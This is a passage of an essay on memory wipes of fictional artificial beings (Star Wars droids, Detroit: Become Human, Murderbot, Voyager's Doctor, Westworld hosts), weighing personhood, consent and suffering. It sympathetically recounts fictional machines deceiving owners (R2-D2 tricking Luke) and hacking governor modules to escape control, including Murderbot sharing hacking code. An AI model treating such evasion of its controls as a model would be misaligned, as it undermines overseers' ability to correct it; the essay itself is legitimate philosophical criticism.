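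The wipes may also affect which droids people care about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Plight of Star Wars' Droids* (2013) proposes that people extend sympathy to artificial beings that look human. *Resisting Their Programming* (Kee, 2023) disagrees, arguing that a droid counts as living in these stories when it has a distinct "human" identity, whatever it looks like. People care about R2-D2, a beeping cylinder, so Kee seems closer to the truth. But a distinct identity takes time to develop, and a droid whose memory is wiped after every mission will struggle to acquire one.

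### Droids as slaves, and the one who says so

Many critics have concluded that droids are slaves. Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?* compares the Jawas' dark, crowded vehicle to a slave ship and Owen's inspection of the goods to a slave market. It also argues that nobody would need restraining bolts unless droids had wills of their own. Pop Culture Detective's *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* relies on a definition of slavery as one intelligent being owning another and having absolute power over it.

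Restraining bolts are weak evidence, since people also restrain sheep with fences and cars with handbrakes. R2-D2's trick is better evidence, because he works out what Luke wants and uses it to deceive him. Even so, he runs away to find another owner rather than to be free, since he says he is the property of Obi-Wan Kenobi. Neither droid objects to ownership itself, and C-3PO scolds R2-D2 for leaving Luke, whom he calls his "rightful owner".

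In *Solo* (2018), L3-37 is the co-pilot of the gambler Lando Calrissian and has built herself out of parts from other droids. She tells spectators at a droid fight that droids are sentient and have rights. When Lando asks if she needs anything, she replies, "Equal rights?" During a robbery at the mines of Kessel, she removes another droid's restraining bolt and encourages him to free others, which starts a revolt that also releases the mine's living slaves. Guards destroy her in the fighting, and Lando runs into the crossfire to recover what is left. To escape, the crew load her knowledge of star routes into the computer of his ship, the *Millennium Falcon*.

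The official website's *L3-37* presents this as a way for her "to live on in a new form". Pop Culture Detective calls it a fate worse than death, since she goes from being a free agent to being part of a ship, which Lando loses in a card game at the end of the film. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let's Talk About SOLO's Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018) goes further and concludes that the film ends up siding with the people who run the droid fights.

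It is unclear whether L3-37 is still conscious inside the ship. If she isn't, there is little wrong with the crew using a dead friend's maps. If she is, the emergency excuses putting her there, because everyone aboard would otherwise have died, but it doesn't excuse leaving her there afterwards. A philosophy chapter, *Friendship, Love, and Sex with Droids in Solo* (2023), argues that Lando and L3-37 show all the hallmarks of love, which makes it worse that he stakes the ship on a hand of cards. In both L3-37's case and C-3PO's, the owners keep whatever is useful to them. C-3PO's wipe removes his memories but leaves a working translator, while L3-37's friends save her memories but lose the pilot who argued with them.

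### Excuses for owning a droid

The simplest reply to the slavery reading is that droids feel nothing. George Lucas seems to have held something like this view. According to Wookieepedia, he came up with the idea of droid rights in the early 2000s, but said in 2004 and 2005 that droids had no soul and were only programmed to act like human beings. Lucas has some authority over the world he created, but a being without a soul might still feel pain. In *Return of the Jedi* (1983), a droid screams as a torturer applies hot irons to it. Engineers could build a machine that screamed without suffering, but it is hard to see why they would.

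Some droids deny having feelings. In *The Clone Wars*, AZI-3 tells a soldier that it has "always wanted to have human feelings" but doesn't have them, as quoted in Wookieepedia's *Droid*. Something that felt nothing would be unlikely to have always wanted feelings. In *The Mandalorian*, a wounded man's creed forbids any living thing to see his face, so IG-11 says he isn't alive to persuade the man to let him remove the helmet and treat him. Because the droid has a kind reason to say this, his statement is poor evidence that it is true. Owners don't need to be certain that droids suffer to have reason to stop routine wipes. If there is a fair chance that they do, giving up the wipes is a small sacrifice to avoid a serious wrong.

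A second reply is that droids are loyal. A reader commenting on Alpaugh's essay calls them "metallic, highly intelligent space pets" and says the slavery reading would be more convincing if more of them tried to escape. The same reader observes that droids can't stop anyone from switching them off or wiping them, which largely explains why so few try to escape. Loyalty is also compatible with slavery. The Patriot Post (2016) points out that ancient Romans celebrated it in their slaves for centuries.

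Suppose engineers built a droid that wanted nothing more than to translate for people. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making robots of this kind, even if they are persons. He argues that brainwashing a human into servitude overrides what she already wanted, whereas the robot has no earlier wishes to override and may flourish by doing the work it loves. Douglas Adams had already made the idea uncomfortable in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where a cow bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

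The second diner has a point, but most readers remain uneasy. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who also discuss Adams's cow, offer an explanation. They argue that anyone who makes a being with the moral status of a human should make it able to appreciate its own worth and free to question its initial values. The cow meets neither condition, since it values itself as a meal. A translator droid might meet both if it loved languages as some people do and could come to prefer something else.

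Built-in contentment may therefore excuse giving a droid work, but not owning one. A droid that loves translating would keep translating even if nobody owned it. Ownership matters when the owner wants to do something the droid would refuse, such as sell it to a stranger or erase its memory. Even Luke, about the kindest master in the saga, sends both droids to the gangster Jabba as a gift in *Return of the Jedi* without telling C-3PO, who finds out when Luke's message plays. The gift is part of a rescue plan, and C-3PO might have agreed to it if Luke had asked.

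The way people in *Star Wars* treat droids also casts doubt on the claim that droids are content. If engineers could reliably build contented droids, nobody would have to fit them with restraining bolts or wipe them for becoming independent. If a droid seems content because somebody wipes it whenever it stops being content, its apparent contentment is no evidence that it accepts its position.

Finally, one could object that the droids are comic characters who were never meant to support this much argument. Lucas modelled C-3PO and R2-D2 on two squabbling peasants in Akira Kurosawa's *The Hidden Fortress* (1958). Their comic role is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the films of endorsing slavery, but it doesn't justify Organa's order to wipe C-3PO's memory. The joke at the end of *Revenge of the Sith*, when R2-D2 chuckles, depends on C-3PO minding what is about to happen to him, which a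 mere translation device could not do.

### Kara and the player

Quantic Dream's video game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018) also begins with a wipe that looks like maintenance, but shows it from the android's point of view. In the Detroit of 2038, shops sell androids as household appliances. A man named Todd collects his android housekeeper, Kara, from a shop that has repaired her. The assistant asks how she came to be so badly damaged, and Todd says a car hit her. The assistant hopes Todd doesn't mind that the repair meant resetting her memory, and he raises no objection.

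At the house, the player makes Kara pick up rubbish and wash the dishes while Todd takes drugs and his young daughter, Alice, keeps out of his way. If the player explores, Alice's drawings reveal that Todd broke Kara. The reset benefited Todd because it made Kara, a witness to his violence, forget what he had done to her. Owen and Organa, by contrast, wanted a droid to forget other people's secrets.

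That night Todd goes upstairs to beat Alice and orders Kara to stay where she is. The order appears as a red wall, which the player can break through to protect the girl. If the player obeys instead, Todd kills Alice. Until then, Kara's obedience, which the player acts out with the controller, could have passed for contentment. Kara was built to look after a family, and she still wants to look after Alice once she is free to refuse, so some of that contentment was real. This supports the distinction between work and ownership, since she leaves her owner but keeps the job she cares about.

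Later, Kara and Alice ask for help from Zlatko, a man who claims he can get androids to safety. He straps Kara into a machine in his basement and starts to erase her memory so that he can sell her. A buyer would have no use for a runaway who loves a child, and the wipe would make her saleable again. The player has a short time to free her. If the attempt fails, the reset finishes and Kara obeys Zlatko, no longer knowing who Alice is. The player can still restore her memory by moving her around the house and finding things that trigger it. If that fails too, her storyline ends.

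Players come closest to learning what it is like to be wiped at the start of the game, when they know as little as Kara does about her earlier life and have to discover it with her. After Kara is reset in Zlatko's house, players still remember Alice, so they are more like a friend who remembers on Kara's behalf. R2-D2 is in the same position throughout the original trilogy, but he never tells C-3PO what C-3PO has forgotten.

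The player's ability to act still changes how the wipe looks. C-3PO can only say "Oh, no!", and his wipe is over before the audience has had time to object. Kara's happens while the player is trying to prevent it, so the player has to treat it as something that matters to her. The chance of recovery is less helpful, because it implies that the machine only blocked her memories, as a partition does, and encourages the thought that a real self will always overcome a wipe. If Kara finds nothing in that house, she has suffered the same wrong as if she had recovered everything, but she has lost far more.

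Players also have a selfish reason to resist Zlatko, because they would lose one of the game's three main characters. They would fight almost as hard to keep a good weapon. After each chapter, the game shows what percentage of players took each path, but not whether they acted out of concern for Kara or a wish to see the rest of her story. A better test would be to tell half the players beforehand that androids in this world feel nothing, then ask everyone whether Zlatko had wronged her. If both halves fought equally hard but gave different answers, how hard players fight in the basement would be poor evidence of what they believe about androids.

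## Erasing a machine's memory of a disaster: Murderbot and Star Trek: Voyager

Kara's reset protected Todd more or less by accident, since the shop was just repairing an appliance. In Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries* and in an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, people erase a machine's memories because of what they contain. Each machine was at the centre of a disaster in which people died, and each later tries to find out what it has forgotten.

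### Fifty-seven deaths at a mine

Murderbot is a SecUnit, a guard that a company builds from machine parts and cloned human tissue and rents to clients. A governor module in its head was designed to punish disobedience by burning out small pieces of its brain, but Murderbot has secretly hacked it and uses its freedom mainly to watch soap operas. It calls itself Murderbot because it believes it killed 57 people on an earlier contract at a mine. The company purged its memory of the killings and hired it out again.

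Menendez, in *Rebel Cyborgs*, explains that the purge cleared the unit's memory drive but left remnants in its brain tissue. The company uses human tissue partly to save money, and that choice left the purge incomplete. The remnants are frightening but do not explain what happened. Brett (2026), in *Review of Murderbot*, describes how Murderbot in the television version recites lines from its favourite show to calm itself while reliving these memories.

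In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), Murderbot goes back to the mine with "only vague memories of the massacre". It tells ART, the powerful AI piloting the ship it is on, that either its governor module failed and caused the killings, or it hacked the module so that it could kill. It thinks the first is true but can't rule out the second, partly because the SecUnits in the shows it watches are always killers who might turn on their clients at any moment. ART alters Murderbot's body so that it can pass for a human with implants, and Murderbot takes a job as a bodyguard to get to the mining settlement.

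In the abandoned mine, Murderbot finds records of what happened. A corporation trying to shut down a rival's mine had sent malware that made the governor modules of several SecUnits fail together. Murderbot took part in the massacre but didn't plan or choose it, and other units were killing people too. Menendez points out that the SecUnits' reputation for violence made them convenient scapegoats for the sabotage.

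The purge therefore erased what the guard knew as a witness to a crime, as well as returning it to service, and left it believing the story that suited the criminals. It was also poor maintenance, because if the unit really had been a willing killer, the company would have been renting it to new clients with its character unchanged and its memory of the warning signs gone.

### The doctor who saved his friend

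*Voyager*'s doctor is a computer program that appears as a hologram of a man. The ship is decades from home and has no other doctor. In "Latent Image" (1999), he notices that someone has operated on the brain of Harry Kim, a young officer. The technique is his own, but he has no memory of the operation.

*Latent Image* (DeCandido, 2021) recounts how the Doctor asks a crewmate, Seven of Nine, to examine his program and an hour later has forgotten asking her. She finds that something is blocking his access to memories from eighteen months earlier. He suspects an intruder, so before switching himself off he tells the computer to copy his last 48 hours of memories and sets a camera to take a picture every five seconds. Someone deletes the memories, but the computer restores them, and the pictures show that it was Captain Janeway.

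Eventually Janeway lets the Doctor see the rest. An alien weapon had wounded Kim and another ensign, Ahni Jetal, and both were dying. They had equal chances of survival, but the Doctor had time to treat only one. He treated Kim, and Jetal died. Afterwards he couldn't stop asking himself why he had picked Kim, and the only answer he could find was that Kim was his friend. He broke down in the mess hall, shouting and throwing fruit, and Janeway had his memories of Jetal and the event erased.

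### Janeway's two defences

In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit quote Janeway's technical explanation that the Doctor had developed "a feedback loop" between his ethical and cognitive subroutines. He was having the same thoughts over and over, and the crew couldn't stop it. Janeway defends the deletion to Seven in two ways that are inconsistent with each other.

Her first defence is that the Doctor is a machine. The Avocado's *You Talking Trek to Me?* (2021) describes her ordering coffee from a replicator, the device that makes the ship's food, and remarking that it never gets the temperature right. She thinks the replicator only follows its programming, even if it seems to have a mind of its own, and that the Doctor is more like it than like a human being. Her second defence, quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2017), is to ask whether she should stand by while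 a member of her crew puts a phaser to his own head. This conflicts with the first defence, because it treats the Doctor as someone whose life she has a duty to save, and nobody has such a duty to a replicator.

The second defence is much better. The Doctor was in no condition to make decisions, and anyone on board might have died while he was ill. In an emergency, real doctors may treat a patient who can't consent. When he asks Janeway how she would like an operation without her consent or knowledge, she says that if it saved her life she "could live with it". But she would have to know about the operation to live with it. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient tells her when she wakes up, and Janeway had eighteen months to tell the Doctor.

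Janeway's later wipes are harder to excuse as emergency treatment. When the Doctor finds the scar, he is puzzled but well. She erases his discovery, then tries to erase it again after he and Seven report it to her. By then he was well enough to hear a warning and decide whether to go on, although Janeway could reply, correctly, that his questions would lead him back to the breakdown.

The deletion also left the cause of the breakdown in place. The Doctor broke down because he had made friends, which the designers of an emergency program hadn't planned for, and he kept those friends after the wipe. He could have broken down again the next time two patients needed him at once. A reader commenting on DeCandido's review suggests using a random number generator to break ties, which would have been closer to a repair. But that would also have changed how he practises medicine, so he would have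 been the right person to ask.

The secret also burdened Jetal's friends. According to Memory Alpha, Janeway promised at her funeral that the crew would keep her "in our hearts and in our memories". They then had to avoid mentioning her in front of the ship's doctor, which The Avocado calls disrespectful to her. Lacuna asks something similar of its patients' friends, but they can still talk about the former lover when the patient isn't there, and the former lover is usually still alive.

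### Letting him remember

Seven changes Janeway's mind by asking about herself. She spent most of her life as part of the Borg, who merge people with machines, and TV Tropes quotes her telling the captain that part of her is "not unlike your replicator". She asks whether Janeway will one day abandon her too. Her question is effective because a captain who may rewrite a mind because it runs on hardware would also have some claim on Seven's, even though no one on the ship would call Seven a replicator.

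When the Doctor gets his memories back, he breaks down again and comes around to Janeway's original position. He says he didn't deserve to keep them and tells her to reprogram him, but this time she refuses. "We gave him a soul," she says, and she asks whether the crew have the right to take it away.

Janeway made the Doctor forget when he hadn't asked to, and now she makes him remember when he begs to forget. But if he keeps the memories, he can ask again next month, when he is calmer, and she can still agree, whereas after a secret deletion he doesn't know there is anything to ask about. For someone too distressed to choose, the option that lets him choose later seems better, provided he can bear the wait.

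The wait puts other people's lives at risk, since the ship has no fully working doctor in the meantime. The crew take turns sitting with the Doctor, and after two weeks he is still going over the same decision. Then he notices that Janeway has fallen asleep in her chair with a fever. He sends her to bed and picks up the book she was reading, Dante's *La Vita Nuova*. Joe Menosky, who wrote the script, disliked this ending. In his draft, as the m0vie blog reports, she drifts off and the Doctor reads alone. Menosky thought having her leave went against the premise of the scene. Another drawback of the filmed version is that the Doctor first shows he is recovering by being useful again, which is also what a mechanic would look for in a repaired machine.

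DeCandido approves of Janeway's change of heart because a flesh-and-blood doctor would have had a chance to work through the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because human memories fade, which is part of how people get over things, and the Doctor's don't. In the 2026 series *Starfleet Academy*, according to Nerdist's *STAR TREK*, he has spent 800 years remembering a daughter who died, and he avoids a young hologram because she reminds him of her. CinemaBlend's *How Star Trek* observes that with a perfect memory, the loss might as well have happened yesterday.

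So a being like this might reasonably ask for something that humans get naturally, such as a slow dulling of the pain over several years. That might not have been enough for the Doctor, since he is tormented by the knowledge that he favoured a friend. But he could have tried it, and stopped if it made him careless about his patients.

### Guilt for what one cannot remember

The Doctor remembers his choice in every detail and condemns himself, while Murderbot remembers almost nothing and fears the worst. Locke holds that memory determines who is answerable for an act, and in the passage that the m0vie blog quotes, he considers memories lost "beyond a possibility of retrieving them". Seven retrieves the Doctor's memories, so he was answerable for Jetal even when he did not remember her. Most of Murderbot's memories cannot be recovered, so Locke could largely clear it without knowing what happened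 at the mine.

Murderbot doesn't reason like this, and it seems right not to. If it had hacked its module in order to kill, the company's purge would have removed its memory of the murders but not whatever made it want to kill. It would still have been dangerous, and the victims' families would have had good reason to blame it. The malware clears Murderbot because it shows that Murderbot had no control over what it did. If a stranger seizes a man's arm and hits someone with it, the man isn't to blame, even if he remembers the blow vividly.

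American law takes a similar view of forgetting. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and, after several strokes, said he couldn't remember doing it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that losing the memory didn't by itself make it unconstitutional to execute him, but that he had to be able to understand why the state wanted to punish him. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that people can understand the Civil War without remembering it. The court took Madison's guilt for granted and considered only whether he was fit to be executed, but few people would say that his strokes had made him innocent.

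Murderbot gains this kind of understanding at the mine, where it learns what it did without remembering much more of it, and it applies that understanding to others. Later in the novella it gives its hacking code to a ComfortUnit, a construct built for sex, even though the ComfortUnit has tried several times to stop or kill it on its owner's behalf. Menendez thinks Murderbot can look past the violence because it recognises that someone else was in control.

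The Doctor did have control, so it is fair to ask whether he did anything wrong. He chose to save his friend, which left Jetal with no chance when a coin toss would have given her an even one. That is a fair objection, and it is why hospitals don't want doctors choosing between patients on the basis of friendship. But he had only moments to decide, someone would have died whatever he chose, and nobody on board blames him. He punishes himself far more than such a small fault deserves.

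It doesn't follow that the Doctor ought to feel nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he got over it too easily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, which people feel about things they themselves have done, whether or not they are to blame. Both machines have reason to feel it. A wipe can spare them the pain, but Janeway's also took away the Doctor's chance to learn that regret is different from guilt.

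### Who is owed the truth

Murderbot has a strong claim to know the truth because it is guarding people without knowing whether it might kill them. In *All Systems Red*, the first novella, an enemy's program starts to take over Murderbot's body. Murderbot tells its clients to kill it, and when they hesitate, it shoots itself. A guard who would do that could surely have been trusted with a report on the mine. The clients also have a claim, since they are living with an armed machine whose record the company has hidden. So do the relatives of the 57 dead, who never learned which corporation was responsible.

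The truth did harm the Doctor, at least at first, and some people would rather not know. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline the test that would tell them whether they will get it. But they know the test exists and can change their minds, whereas the Doctor could ask what had happened to him only because he came across a scar. Janeway could have told him that he had been ill after losing a patient, that the crew had sealed his memories of it, and that he could open them when he wished. He would probably have opened them, but with some warning and with friends beside him.

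The reader of DeCandido's review who suggested a random number generator also thinks Janeway should have told the Doctor that Jetal died of her wounds and that the alien weapon had damaged his program. The crew could then have mourned her openly. This lie would have been kinder and more believable than pretending she never existed. But it would have left him with a false idea of how he behaves under pressure, and the crew have to rely on that behaviour when he treats patients.

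Janeway told the Doctor that she had acted "for your own benefit and the welfare of this entire crew". Both motives seem sincere, and they are hard to separate because relieving his distress also put him back on duty. A wipe can be defensible even if it suits the person who orders it, so a better test is whether that person is willing to let the patient find out afterwards. The company at the mine fails this test completely, and Janeway meets it only after eighteen months.

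### A copy in the company archive

The first season of the television series *Murderbot* ended in July 2025 with a memory wipe that isn't in the novella. Technicians erase Murderbot's memories and install a new governor module. The A.V. Club's *Murderbot ends on notes of melodrama and melancholy* calls it "for all practical purposes, gone" after this. It no longer knows the survey team whose lives it saved. TV Insider's *‘Murderbot’ Finale* describes it drawing a weapon on one of them, Ratthi, because it has orders to. The company then sends it to control a crowd of union protesters. A memory of the massacre disables it, and it stands there while the protesters attack it.

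The team's lawyer gets a court order seconds before the company destroys the unit's body. Meanwhile Gurathin, a team member with computer implants, has got into the company's archive. Gizmodo's *The ‘Murderbot’ Finale Was Note-Perfect* recounts that he finds Murderbot's data by searching for its enormous collection of soap opera episodes. He carries the data out in his own head and loads it back into Murderbot, which then knows its friends again.

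Psychological and physical continuity both suggest that Murderbot survived. The restored unit has the old memories, from the right source, and the same body and brain tissue. If the court order had arrived too late, Gurathin might have put the data into a different SecUnit, and anyone who believes in psychological continuity could still have accepted that unit as Murderbot. But an archive can supply any number of copies. If he had loaded two SecUnits, neither would have been Murderbot under the rule that only one later being can continue a person, though each would have remembered the team equally well. Parfit would say that this shows how little identity matters, since the original would have had much the same reason to care about either of them.

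A stored copy makes a wipe a pause only if someone is going to restore it. The company had kept Murderbot's data but was about to destroy its body, so hearing about the archive would have been no comfort. Whether Murderbot was dying on the technicians' table depended on what Gurathin did later, just as a stopped heart means death only if nobody restarts it in time. The technicians deserve no more credit for the rescue than a poisoner does when a hospital saves the victim.

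The A.V. Club calls the ease of the restoration "nearly laughable", although Gurathin warns that some pieces may be missing. Murderbot seems changed afterwards, and Gizmodo can't tell whether this is due to lost code or growth. Losing a few pieces would be a loss like Joel's, and wouldn't threaten Murderbot's survival.

### The unit in between

Between the wipe and the rescue, someone else may have been using Murderbot's body. The wiped unit walked around the station, took orders and took a beating from a crowd. Then strangers told it that it was free, and one of them loaded Murderbot's memories into it. If the restored Murderbot also remembers the riot, the wiped unit has kept its own memories and gained Murderbot's, much as *Severance*'s reintegrated Petey keeps both of his lives. If the download replaced everything, Murderbot's friends erased the wiped unit's memories just as the company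 had erased Murderbot's.

Strange Horizons argues that being a person in this story means being recognised as one by others, especially by those who profit from denying it. On that view, the wiped unit has a very weak claim to personhood, because the company treats it as equipment and the survey team treat it as a damaged Murderbot. This counts against the theory, since a being nobody recognises as a person can still suffer, as the unit evidently does in front of the protesters.

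The wiped unit would lose little by being restored, for a different reason. It has existed only briefly, it has no friends or plans, and its governor module punishes it for disobeying. On McMahan's account of why death is bad, it has only a weak interest in continuing as it is. It can't give informed consent to the restoration because it has no idea whom it would become, but leaving it in that state until it understood would be cruel.

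These excuses weaken with time. Publishers Weekly's review of *Artificial Condition* puts the massacre some 35,000 hours in the past, or about four years. The Murderbot that readers know is what remained after the company purged the unit's memory of the mine. Suppose Gurathin had searched further back in the archive, found the unit as it was before the mine, and loaded that version over everything since. He would have rescued an earlier victim of the same company but destroyed his friend. By then the later self had its own attachments and projects, and the earlier one's claim to the body had become much weaker, as the original woman's may have done in *Dollhouse* once Dr Saunders had a life of her own. Murderbot never asks anyone to bring the earlier unit back. At the end of the season it leaves the team during the night and boards a ship for a distant mining planet to learn what happened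 there.

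## Remembering past the reset: how Westworld's hosts become persons

Murderbot has one terrible day to investigate, but the hosts in *Westworld* have lost thousands of days. Many were just as bad, because Delos, the company that owns the park, lets guests do whatever they like to the hosts. Marvin (2020), in *Memory Altering Technologies and the Capacity to Forgive*, explains that the park's designers believed these encounters had no victims, since a machine can't come to real harm. The resets provide a second excuse, because even if a host does suffer, she will have forgotten it by morning, which can make her suffering seem to matter less.

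### A day in the loop

Each host has a loop, a scripted day that repeats. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter, wakes up, greets her father on the porch and rides into town, where she may meet her sweetheart Teddy, another host. *These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends*, a master's thesis on the series, notes that the loop starts again at the end of the day if no guest gets involved. If a guest does, the day can go anywhere. In the first episode a guest called the Man in Black kills Teddy and drags Dolores off to a barn. According to *The Original (Westworld)*, he is upset that she doesn't recognise him after thirty years of visits. Technicians then repair the hosts' bodies, erase their memories of the day and return them to the start of their loops.

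Robert Ford, who runs the park, has just given some hosts an update called the reveries, small gestures that draw on memories from before the reset. Starry Mag's *Westworld* describes Clementine, who works in the saloon, touching her mouth with a fingertip as if remembering a kiss. A technician asks how this can work if the park purges every host's memory at the end of each cycle. Bernard Lowe, the head of programming, explains that the old memories stay in place until new ones overwrite them. So the reset works partly by cutting hosts off from their memories, which can survive it, as traces in Murderbot's brain tissue survived a purge.

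The hosts soon recall more than gestures. A bandit called Walter kills six other hosts, and the Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld and the Bicameral Mind* (2016) notes that all six had killed him in earlier runs. Maeve Millay, who manages the saloon, draws a technician she has glimpsed in a flashback. The Julian Jaynes Society recounts that when she goes to hide the drawing under a floorboard, she finds a collection of similar ones she doesn't remember making. When another man attacks Dolores in the barn, she can't fire her gun at him until she remembers the Man in Black there and hears a voice telling her to kill.

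### From the pyramid to the maze

Ford's late partner, Arnold Weber, wanted the hosts to be conscious. In dialogue quoted on IMDb, Ford tells Bernard that Arnold pictured consciousness as a pyramid, with memory at the base, then improvisation, then self-interest. Arnold never reached the top, but he took his idea of what might be there from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes.

*The Trippy Theory of Consciousness at the Heart of Westworld* explains that Jaynes's 1976 bestseller, *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, argued that people became conscious only about three thousand years ago. According to *Westworld and the Bicameral Mind* (Kuijsten, 2016), Jaynes believed that the two halves of the brain used to work more independently. Under stress, the right half sent information to the left as a voice, which people took for a god, a chief or a dead ancestor.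 The voices faded as people learned to be conscious through metaphorical language. When Bernard says he thought the theory was discredited, Ford replies that it could still be a blueprint for an artificial mind. Arnold had used it as one, letting the hosts hear their programming as a voice in the hope that their own would eventually take over.

In the finale, Arnold replaces the pyramid with a maze, telling Dolores that consciousness is "a journey inward". The Man in Black has spent the season looking for this maze as if it were somewhere in the park. Kuijsten interprets the maze's centre as the point where Arnold's guiding voice becomes a host's own inner dialogue. The series shows this by seating Dolores opposite Arnold and then replacing him with Dolores herself.

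Ford adds that suffering was Arnold's key insight and had led the hosts to their awakening. The series therefore encourages three different beliefs: that a being needs memory to suffer, that it needs memory to be a person, and that remembering its suffering makes it conscious. The excuse for the resets depends only on the first.

### Whether remembered pain makes a host conscious

Jaynes used "consciousness" to mean introspection. A Greek warrior who obeyed a god's voice might have lacked introspection but still felt pain when a spear hit him. Philosophers more often follow David Chalmers, who calls a creature conscious if it feels like something to be that creature. Favard, in *The maze wasn't made for you*, thinks Arnold's view is close to Chalmers's, while Ford says consciousness doesn't exist.

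Remembered suffering can't first make a host conscious in Chalmers's sense, because suffering already requires consciousness. If Dolores felt pain when the Man in Black attacked her, she was already conscious that night. Otherwise she had only a record of damage to remember. A technician called Felix tells Maeve that human memories are hazy, whereas hosts recall theirs perfectly and relive them. A host who became conscious for some other reason might therefore replay thirty years of recordings and feel the pain for the first time. Ford's update would then have caused all of that pain, since the host felt none when the guests attacked.

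The claim is more plausible if it is about introspection. Maeve finds drawings that she can't explain and starts to investigate herself. But the drawings would have puzzled her just as much if they had shown somebody who was kind to her. In a later episode, quoted by the Julian Jaynes Society, a character says the hosts can depart from their scripts because they recall past runs: "Out of repetition comes variation". Memories of pleasant events, such as a hundred picnics, would also provide repetition. Pain may give a host a stronger reason to investigate, but it doesn't seem necessary. According to Arnold, Dolores was on the verge of self-awareness before the park opened, when no guest had ever touched her.

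Remembered pain isn't enough either. Walter's memories seem to give him a grudge, but he shows no sign of having reflected on it. Teddy remembers what the Man in Black did to Dolores but, as Gizmodo Australia notes, still can't make himself shoot him. That may show only that his programming controls his actions, since being unable to hit back doesn't make a prisoner less conscious. The series often treats disobedience as a sign of an inner life, but Maeve's escape gives a reason to doubt this. She has Felix alter her settings and plans her way out, and then Bernard shows her that somebody had scripted her rebellion. Favard identifies her next decision, to leave the train and go back for her daughter, as her first act of free will.

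Viewers can't tell from watching whether the hosts feel anything. The series films Dolores's memories in the same style as human experience, which encourages viewers to assume that they feel the same to her, but a director could film the same flashback for a host who felt nothing. The characters' statements aren't much better evidence, because Ford has a business to protect and the hosts speak partly from scripts. When Bernard offers to take away Dolores's grief, she says that she feels spaces opening up inside her, like rooms she has never explored. According to IMDb, he then asks whether the staff wrote that for her, and she answers, "In part."

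None of this shows that the hosts feel nothing. If there is a fair chance that they feel pain, it matters a lot whether forgetting makes that pain acceptable.

### A person for a day

On the morning after a reset, Dolores can hold a conversation, recognise her father and look forward to seeing Teddy. These abilities are enough to make her a person by Locke's definition. They require some memory, since a creature that forgot each second as it passed could not finish a thought, but she doesn't need to remember her earlier runs.

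Dolores's memory before the update was much like that of a real patient, Henry Molaison, except that the youth he remembered had really happened. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for his remaining fifty-five years he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He still knew who he was, remembered his youth and could hold a conversation, and it would be absurd to say that he had stopped being a person.

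Memory isn't sufficient for personhood, since Delos could keep a complete recording of Dolores's thirty years and the recording would not be a person. Arnold's pyramid fits this view because it places other abilities above memory. One of them is self-interest, but the Julian Jaynes Society objects that all animals have it, so it can't be what distinguishes a person either.

The resets also harm a person by preventing her from directing her life over time. Dolores and Teddy talk about going away together someday, and every reset returns them to the beginning of that conversation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Consciousness, memory and value*, a 2016 commentary on the series, treats it as a thought experiment and describes two conflicting reactions. It is a relief that a badly treated host can't remember what happened, but depriving her of memory also seems wrong, because it takes away her life's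 coherence and any chance of longer-term projects. Both reactions can be right, because sparing her a bad memory doesn't restore her plans. If Dolores has an inner life, she was probably a person before the update, and remembering gives her a chance to live as one.

### An operation the patient will forget

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in hospital, not knowing whether he has had his operation. Patients can't have an anaesthetic because they have to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards a drug makes them forget the last few hours. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which one he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much rather be the patient who has already suffered for ten hours, and he thinks most people would agree.

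Parfit includes the amnesia to make the comparison between past and future pain fair, not to show that forgotten pain doesn't count. If he could remember yesterday's pain, the memory might itself be painful, and he could have no such memory of pain still to come. With the drug, he has only a belief about the pain and the ability to imagine it, whether it is past or future. In a second version without amnesia, either he suffered for five hours yesterday and the operation is over, or he suffered for two and has another hour to come. He still prefers the five hours, because his relief comes from the pain being over and has little to do with forgetting it.

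A survey described by Dance of Reason (2016) supports him. In it, 73 per cent of people preferred ten forgotten hours of pain in the past to one hour in the future, and 84 per cent did when the question didn't mention forgetting. Lee and colleagues (2022), however, suggest that by adulthood, being able to remember an experience affects how much people value it and makes them less biased towards the future. *Why are people so darn past biased?* reports far more people with the opposite bias than expected, and questions how widely Parfit's case applies. But these studies are about when people would rather have pain, and someone who would rather have it in the past can still think it was bad.

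The patient whose operation is still to come is a better guide to Dolores's situation. If he learns that he faces an hour of agony this afternoon, it won't comfort him much that he will have forgotten it by evening. Parfit compares him to a man who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. The man won't remember the pain afterwards, but he still has reason to dread it. If someone told Dolores at breakfast what would happen in the barn that night, she would have good reason to run, even if she also knew about the reset.

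Parfit says that some writers think a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic. On this view, people needn't worry about future pain if they will have no memories while it lasts and won't remember it later. Dolores's night in the barn comes fairly close to this. She keeps her scripted past, but she can't remember her earlier runs during that night and won't remember the night in later ones. Parfit calls the claim controversial, and even if it were true, it would show only that Dolores needn't worry about the pain for her own sake. Others would still have reason to help her, just as a doctor has reason to help a stranger in pain even though they share no memories.

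Parfit thinks that people may not care at all about a pain once it is over. He imagines learning that he has just had a month of agony and forgotten it, and says that he would regret the wasted month but view the agony itself with "complete indifference". But he also imagines learning that his mother suffered for months before she died, and this would distress him greatly, although her pain is just as much in the past. So other people can have good reason to care about someone's past pain even if that person is indifferent to it. This means Dolores's good mood each morning doesn't excuse what the guests and technicians did to her. They are in the son's position, and have good reason to care about her pain even though she seems untroubled by it.

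### A drug that works only on memory

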